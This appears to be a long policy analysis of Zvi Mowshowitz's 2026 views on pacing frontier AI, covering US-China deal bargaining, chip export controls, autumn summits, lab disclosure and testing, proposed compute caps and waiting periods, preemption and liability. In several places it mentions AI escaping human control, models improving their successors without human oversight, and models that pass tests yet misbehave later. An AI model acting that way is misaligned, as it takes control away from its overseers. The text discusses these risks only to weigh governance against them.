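In his post on Plan A, Mowshowitz quotes Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that enshrines American superiority, and Prakash, who adds that the United States will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz concedes that if Yishan is right, there are probably no terms that both governments would prefer to having no deal. He thinks even the wisest and most cooperative American government could not concede equality unless China gave it a lot in exchange. Finding such terms, he writes, will "at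 best be difficult". But he points to a long history of agreements that looked impossible until the parties signed them, and he thinks this one would offer both sides a lot. He himself would be content to give away half of everything humanity could ever reach in the universe, though he recognizes that others may not be.

His optimism about a deal depends on how dangerous both governments think a race would be. Suppose a good outcome for the whole world is worth 1, the winner of a race takes all of it, and a deal carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, which leaves 0.95 to divide. If both governments think racing has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each gives itself a 70% chance of winning, then each values the race at 0.63. Together they would demand at least 1.26, so no division of 0.95 can satisfy them both. If they both put the risk of racing at 50%, each values the race at 0.35, for a total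 of 0.70, which leaves 0.25 to bargain over.

The example is simpler than real governments, but it suggests that both Friedman and Mowshowitz have a point. Better inspection won't lead two governments to a bargain if each expects to win the race safely. Fear of the race can make a bargain possible where none was before, but only if both governments feel it.

### The argument that slowing down hands China the lead

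Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't slow down.

Mowshowitz replied in December 2026, while discussing Amodei's second essay on pacing. Amodei had argued that the United States has other ways to slow or restrain China, that it must weigh its worries about China against the need to be safe, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz responded, "All true." On this view, the reasoning Thompson describes is wrong to claim that America can't slow down at all unless China does, because America can use some of its lead to slow down.

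Mowshowitz has for years disliked framing AI as a race between the United States and China, but he thinks any serious plan must acknowledge that the two countries distrust each other, because people in Washington would otherwise dismiss it. He also distinguishes the present contest from a deliberate national race. As he describes it, the United States lets OpenAI and Anthropic go at full speed and makes some attempt to deny China chips, while people dismiss almost any safety measure by default as losing to China.

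His reply covers only part of the problem, because a lead gives only a limited amount of time. The AI Futures Project thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown. Lifland writes that the American lead is nowhere near that long, so international coordination is likely to be necessary. He criticizes Amodei for seeming to think a domestic slowdown would be enough. If Lifland is right, the lead allows for better testing and some delay, but not enough time to learn how to align a superintelligence. Mowshowitz's own distrust of current alignment methods supports this conclusion. He also wants to keep a lead for other reasons. In *AI #197* (2026), he warned that new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models were not well ahead.

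Hammond would deal with the American labs first. He thinks they feel trapped mainly by one another and less by China, and that the China question is a bridge "we won't cross until after solving the collective action problem at home". He has a point, because a government that can't restrain its own labs has little to offer in a negotiation. This is compatible with Lifland's claim that domestic restraint won't be enough. But if a treaty takes years, and if daily leaps in capability may be close, diplomats who wait for the labs to agree will probably start too late.

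### Chip controls and cooperation

The other ways to restrain China are mostly export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Amodei asked for three bills. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment. Mowshowitz supports all three based on what he knows, but said he had not read them in full.

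Supporting these bills while wanting a treaty can look inconsistent, because Beijing already suspects that safety is a pretext. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Thorbecke concludes that governments should keep the talks separate from the rest of their economic contest and not use existential risks as bargaining chips.

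Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, recommends almost the opposite. He agrees that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but he thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade in order to get a deal that binds both countries.

Both can be right about different policies. A restriction gives China a reason to sign only if signing would end or ease it. If Washington means to keep the restriction whatever China does, it offers nothing in exchange and confirms the suspicion of containment. The choice of bill therefore matters. Location checks could be useful to both policies, because enforcing a treaty would also require knowing where chips are, although the checks would then have to apply to American chips too. But a congressional veto over sales would make it harder for a president to promise China chips as part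 of a settlement. Controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, whose output would be harder for outsiders to count.

Tighter controls do not appear to have stopped the two governments from talking in 2026. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the November summit, and the leaders still announced an agreement. The agreement was very thin, though, so it is weak evidence about whether China would accept inspections or a compute cap under the same pressure.

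### The talks of autumn 2026

In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Neither government welcomed the idea. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Trump posted on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering". Ten days later, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

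U.S. and Chinese officials were meanwhile doing some of the groundwork. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held an AI dialogue. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither step limits training runs, but an incident channel takes little effort to set up, and diplomats can do it years before a treaty.

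Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted people to keep a role in military decisions. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) points out that the official Chinese account of the talks adds little. Mowshowitz covered the news in *AI #196* (2026) under the heading "A Little Too Super", echoing Trump's remark that superintelligence "may be too super". His one-line summary was "There are going to be some joint guardrails."

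A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down. Chinese lab leaders now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, but jacquesthibs has the impression that their companies take artificial general intelligence seriously but not superintelligence. If so, Mowshowitz's theory of what divides people predicts that the companies will accept testing and incident channels long before they accept a compute cap.

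## What he asks for now and how it differs from his ideal

Much of what Mowshowitz wants done now is domestic, because joint guardrails with China won't restrain an American lab any time soon. He wants more disclosure from labs, officials who can understand what is disclosed, and tests that labs have to pass. He also wants federal law to leave the states and the courts free to act. Most of this would not slow AI by itself.

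### Transparency, expertise and testing

Outsiders can examine the models a lab sells, but a lab may use a more capable model internally before anyone else hears of it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reprinted a statement by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who would start by having American labs disclose more about frontier training, internal deployment, the pace of progress, and their systems' risks and safeguards.

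Disclosure is of little use to a government that can't interpret it. The policy researcher Tim Fist suggested starting with transparency, government expertise and the ability to monitor AI development, and better enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz strongly agreed, but warned against doing only those things, because diplomacy also takes time. Both want the rules to focus on frontier development and serious, irreversible harm, without disadvantaging careful labs. Mowshowitz also wants to avoid obstructing the spread of existing AI, or uses such as self-driving cars and drug discovery.

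His testing requirement is the only one with a means of enforcement, since a lab that failed would have to stop frontier training until it passed. But a pass would prove little, because people can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, as Xerxes, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who signed the July letter, pointed out.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

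Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *How to pace the US frontier*, describing four ways the government could control the speed of American labs. They had spent less than a week on the proposals and called them tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making labs use all their compute for inference, which means running finished models. The second would require each lab to devote perhaps 70% of its compute to serving outside users and 25% to safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The third would bar labs from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. The fourth is a ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would enforce by examining each lab's safety case.

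Mowshowitz's preferred safety-case option is the ceiling on risk, though he recognizes that it is harder to implement. It has the advantage of rewarding labs for being safe. For example, labs would have a reason to agree to use a safer kind of algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient, because assessors would then assign each lab a lower risk. A lab with a strong safety case could also move ahead and use its more capable models for safety research.

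The government would still have to choose how much risk to allow. Lifland and colleagues give the example of less than 1% existential risk per company per month, which compounds to about 11% over a year for a lab that uses its full allowance. More importantly, nobody can measure such a risk nearly that precisely. An auditor can check how much compute a lab spends on research, but has no comparable way to check how likely a model is to escape human control.

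By December the AI Futures Project was arguing against pacing by safety cases for the time being. Lifland now prefers caps on the compute that labs spend on AI research. Mowshowitz's favorite option may still be the best in the long run, as those who proposed it thought in August, but it is a poor choice for a government that has to act within months.

Lifland and colleagues had a partial answer to his worry about what would count toward a minimum share of compute for safety. The lab would have to publish all the code and results produced with that compute, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A lab that used the allocation to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. This removes much of the incentive to cheat, though a lab could still fill its quota with useless work.

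### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation on 30 November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

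The first two principles closely match what Mowshowitz asked for in July. Embedded evaluators go beyond those requests, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. When OpenAI made a similar announcement, Mowshowitz described it rather warily as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators."

The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Amodei wants to prevent a fully automatic loop, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He would still let labs use AI for routine work such as filtering data, as they have long done. Under his proposal, a milder version of the nine-month rule, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

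Anthropic is meanwhile trying a 14-day wait of its own. The reasoning, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them", 2026), is that even two weeks stops a model from starting work on its successor as soon as its own training ends, and gives researchers time to study the new model first.

Neither wait would delay AI progress much. Lifland estimated that a 60–90 day rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the acceleration, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. The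 delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But if they are roughly right, the delay would be well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

Anthropic's other voluntary step, a training delay of at least six weeks, gains even less time because the company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland estimated the gain at two to three days, and it may be slightly more.

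Mowshowitz objected to the theory behind Amodei's program, which he took to be that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risks of AI acceptable. He complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He saw important truth in the theory, since careless developers can make the risks much worse, and safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems apart from their economic and social effects. But success with today's systems is weak evidence that safeguards will work on systems more capable than the people supervising them, which are the ones Mowshowitz fears.

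Amodei cites one of his recruiting habits as evidence for a "race to the top." When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz liked this, but worried that applicants might cite whatever they thought Anthropic wanted to hear. He also said that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it puts the company at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't.

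### State laws and lawsuits

Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that federal law should set a minimum standard. Preemption, in which federal law bars states from making their own rules on the same matter, could make that standard a maximum instead. In 2025 supporters of preemption tried to block state regulation of AI without passing federal rules to replace it, which Mowshowitz calls absurd. Newer proposals offer something in return, but for frontier AI he would accept at most a very narrow preemption, limited to the specific things the federal law already covers. He is more relaxed about preemption on ordinary matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety.

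The usual argument for preemption is that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty state rules. That matters a good deal to a small company selling an app, but much less to a handful of very rich frontier labs. In regulating those labs, the greater danger is that Congress passes a weak law and states can't respond when something goes wrong. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a friendlier Congress could still write a law that proves too weak.

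Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but he considers liability vital but insufficient because "the incentives do not line up." If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's expected liability is at most $10 billion because it can lose no more than it is worth. Liability would also be unenforceable if AI killed everyone, which is the outcome that worries Mowshowitz most.

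### Why he asks for less than he wants

All of this falls far short of what he thinks the situation calls for. Ideally, he wrote in November, anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone would stop and tell everyone else to stop too. In December he added that it is "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence if nobody has a good plan even for an aligned one and there is no reason to think anyone could align it. Yet he fully endorsed the July letter and its modest request, while admitting that it understated the situation as he saw it.

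One reason he settles for this is that preparation makes sense under almost any forecast. If AI progress slows, a government with better information and a few more experts has lost little. If progress accelerates, it will badly need both. Mowshowitz says the same of Ball's "moderate prudence," which he thinks would require little sacrifice, though on his own forecast it probably won't be enough. He thinks anything much stronger would force harder choices between values that people hold sacred.

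Preparation also keeps later options open, which is his main argument for it. The argument is most convincing for international agreements. It is less clear for a domestic slowdown, because Lifland and colleagues think the government could order American labs to slow down today with essentially no further preparation, though they expect preparation to make the slowdown more effective, with fewer drawbacks.

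The other reason is political, since he believes a blunter letter would have lost signatures. As some evidence for this, the OpenAI employee viemccoy, who opposes stopping, signed it, saying it was the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable." A commenter who sometimes speaks to policymakers found such statements very useful, because officials know they lack expertise and a credible public signal makes it politically safer for them to do more. Another commenter doubted that employees could change US policy, and compared them to the physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons and had little influence.

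The claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun the letter with stronger wording, but Mowshowitz's comments suggest that it isn't quite true. For instance, he would have changed "AI's potential" to AI's "potential upside," and it is hard to believe that many people would have refused to sign because of that change.

### Whether mild wording hides the danger

Nate Soares, who wants a global ban, went through the letter clause by clause and thought it fell short of real candor. He first objected to its opening sentence, which says AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. He imagined experts disagreeing over whether a bridge had a 2–20% chance of disaster or a chance above 90%. He argued that the authorities would close the bridge immediately, and that it would look bad for the engineers to begin a joint statement with the prospect of better commutes.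 Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was the letter's most soft-pedaled sentence and was sad that it wasn't stronger.

Soares also complained that "emerging risks" means different things to different people. A member of the public may think of models that break into other companies' computers, while a signatory may mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the right choice.

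They disagreed more sharply about the letter's references to security measures and oversight. Soares thinks such measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence, and that mentioning them makes the problem sound manageable by normal means. Mowshowitz thinks they are necessary but insufficient. He would first get people to agree to the necessary steps and, in many cases, show them later that those steps aren't enough.

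Soares suggested saying in the letter that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz strongly preferred this version and thought people ought to be able to say it, since it only says "may." But he expected that many of the signers would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it.

This is a good defense of signing the letter, and Soares was glad the letter existed. But it doesn't answer his complaint that readers will underestimate the danger. Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed, and nobody could have guessed from the text that he puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse at something like 40%. Thomas gave his estimate separately, and Mowshowitz states his own views bluntly in his newsletter. A mild joint statement does less harm when its signatories speak bluntly elsewhere, but far more people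 will read the joint statement. Mowshowitz's plan to show later that the letter is insufficient also requires enough time, and he wrote in the same post that time was running out.

### Whether preparation leads to a ban or to tyranny

Other critics think the letter already goes too far. Some see any groundwork for a deal as "international tyranny", and others suspect the labs of seeking profit. One reader quoted by InfoQ accused Anthropic of exploiting panic to obtain a federal charter like a bank's, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to become protected monopolies before competing with Google, open-source developers or China.

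Mowshowitz mostly brushed these critics off in July, writing, "Consider your opinions noted, good sirs. We get letters." His policy requests are a better answer to the charge about monopolies. A company seeking shelter behind federal rules would want them to override state law and protect it from lawsuits, and he opposes both.

He also says that opponents ignore the difference between preparing to slow AI and slowing it. He is right that the signatories did not ask for a ban, but this doesn't answer someone who fears that preparation will make one more likely, which it presumably will. Micah Carroll signed partly because the world may want an indefinite ban, and Mowshowitz thinks intervention may be necessary quite soon.

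A stronger reply is that refusing to prepare won't prevent governments from intervening. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the pace of AI in the near future, and to use a flawed method if nobody has developed a better one. If Lifland and colleagues are right that Washington could already order a slowdown, opponents of a slowdown also have an interest in deciding beforehand who may order one and what would end it.

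The fear of tyranny deserves a fuller answer than Mowshowitz gave it. He reprinted Daniel Faggella's remark that tyranny is one terrible extreme, releasing uncontrollable AI in all directions is another, and the letter aims for somewhere near the middle. That is reasonable, but whether a policy ends up near the middle depends on how much discretion it gives officials. Of the options Lifland and colleagues describe, Mowshowitz likes the ceiling on risk best, but they warn that it is less robust than the others to a malicious or incompetent government because assessing risk is subjective.
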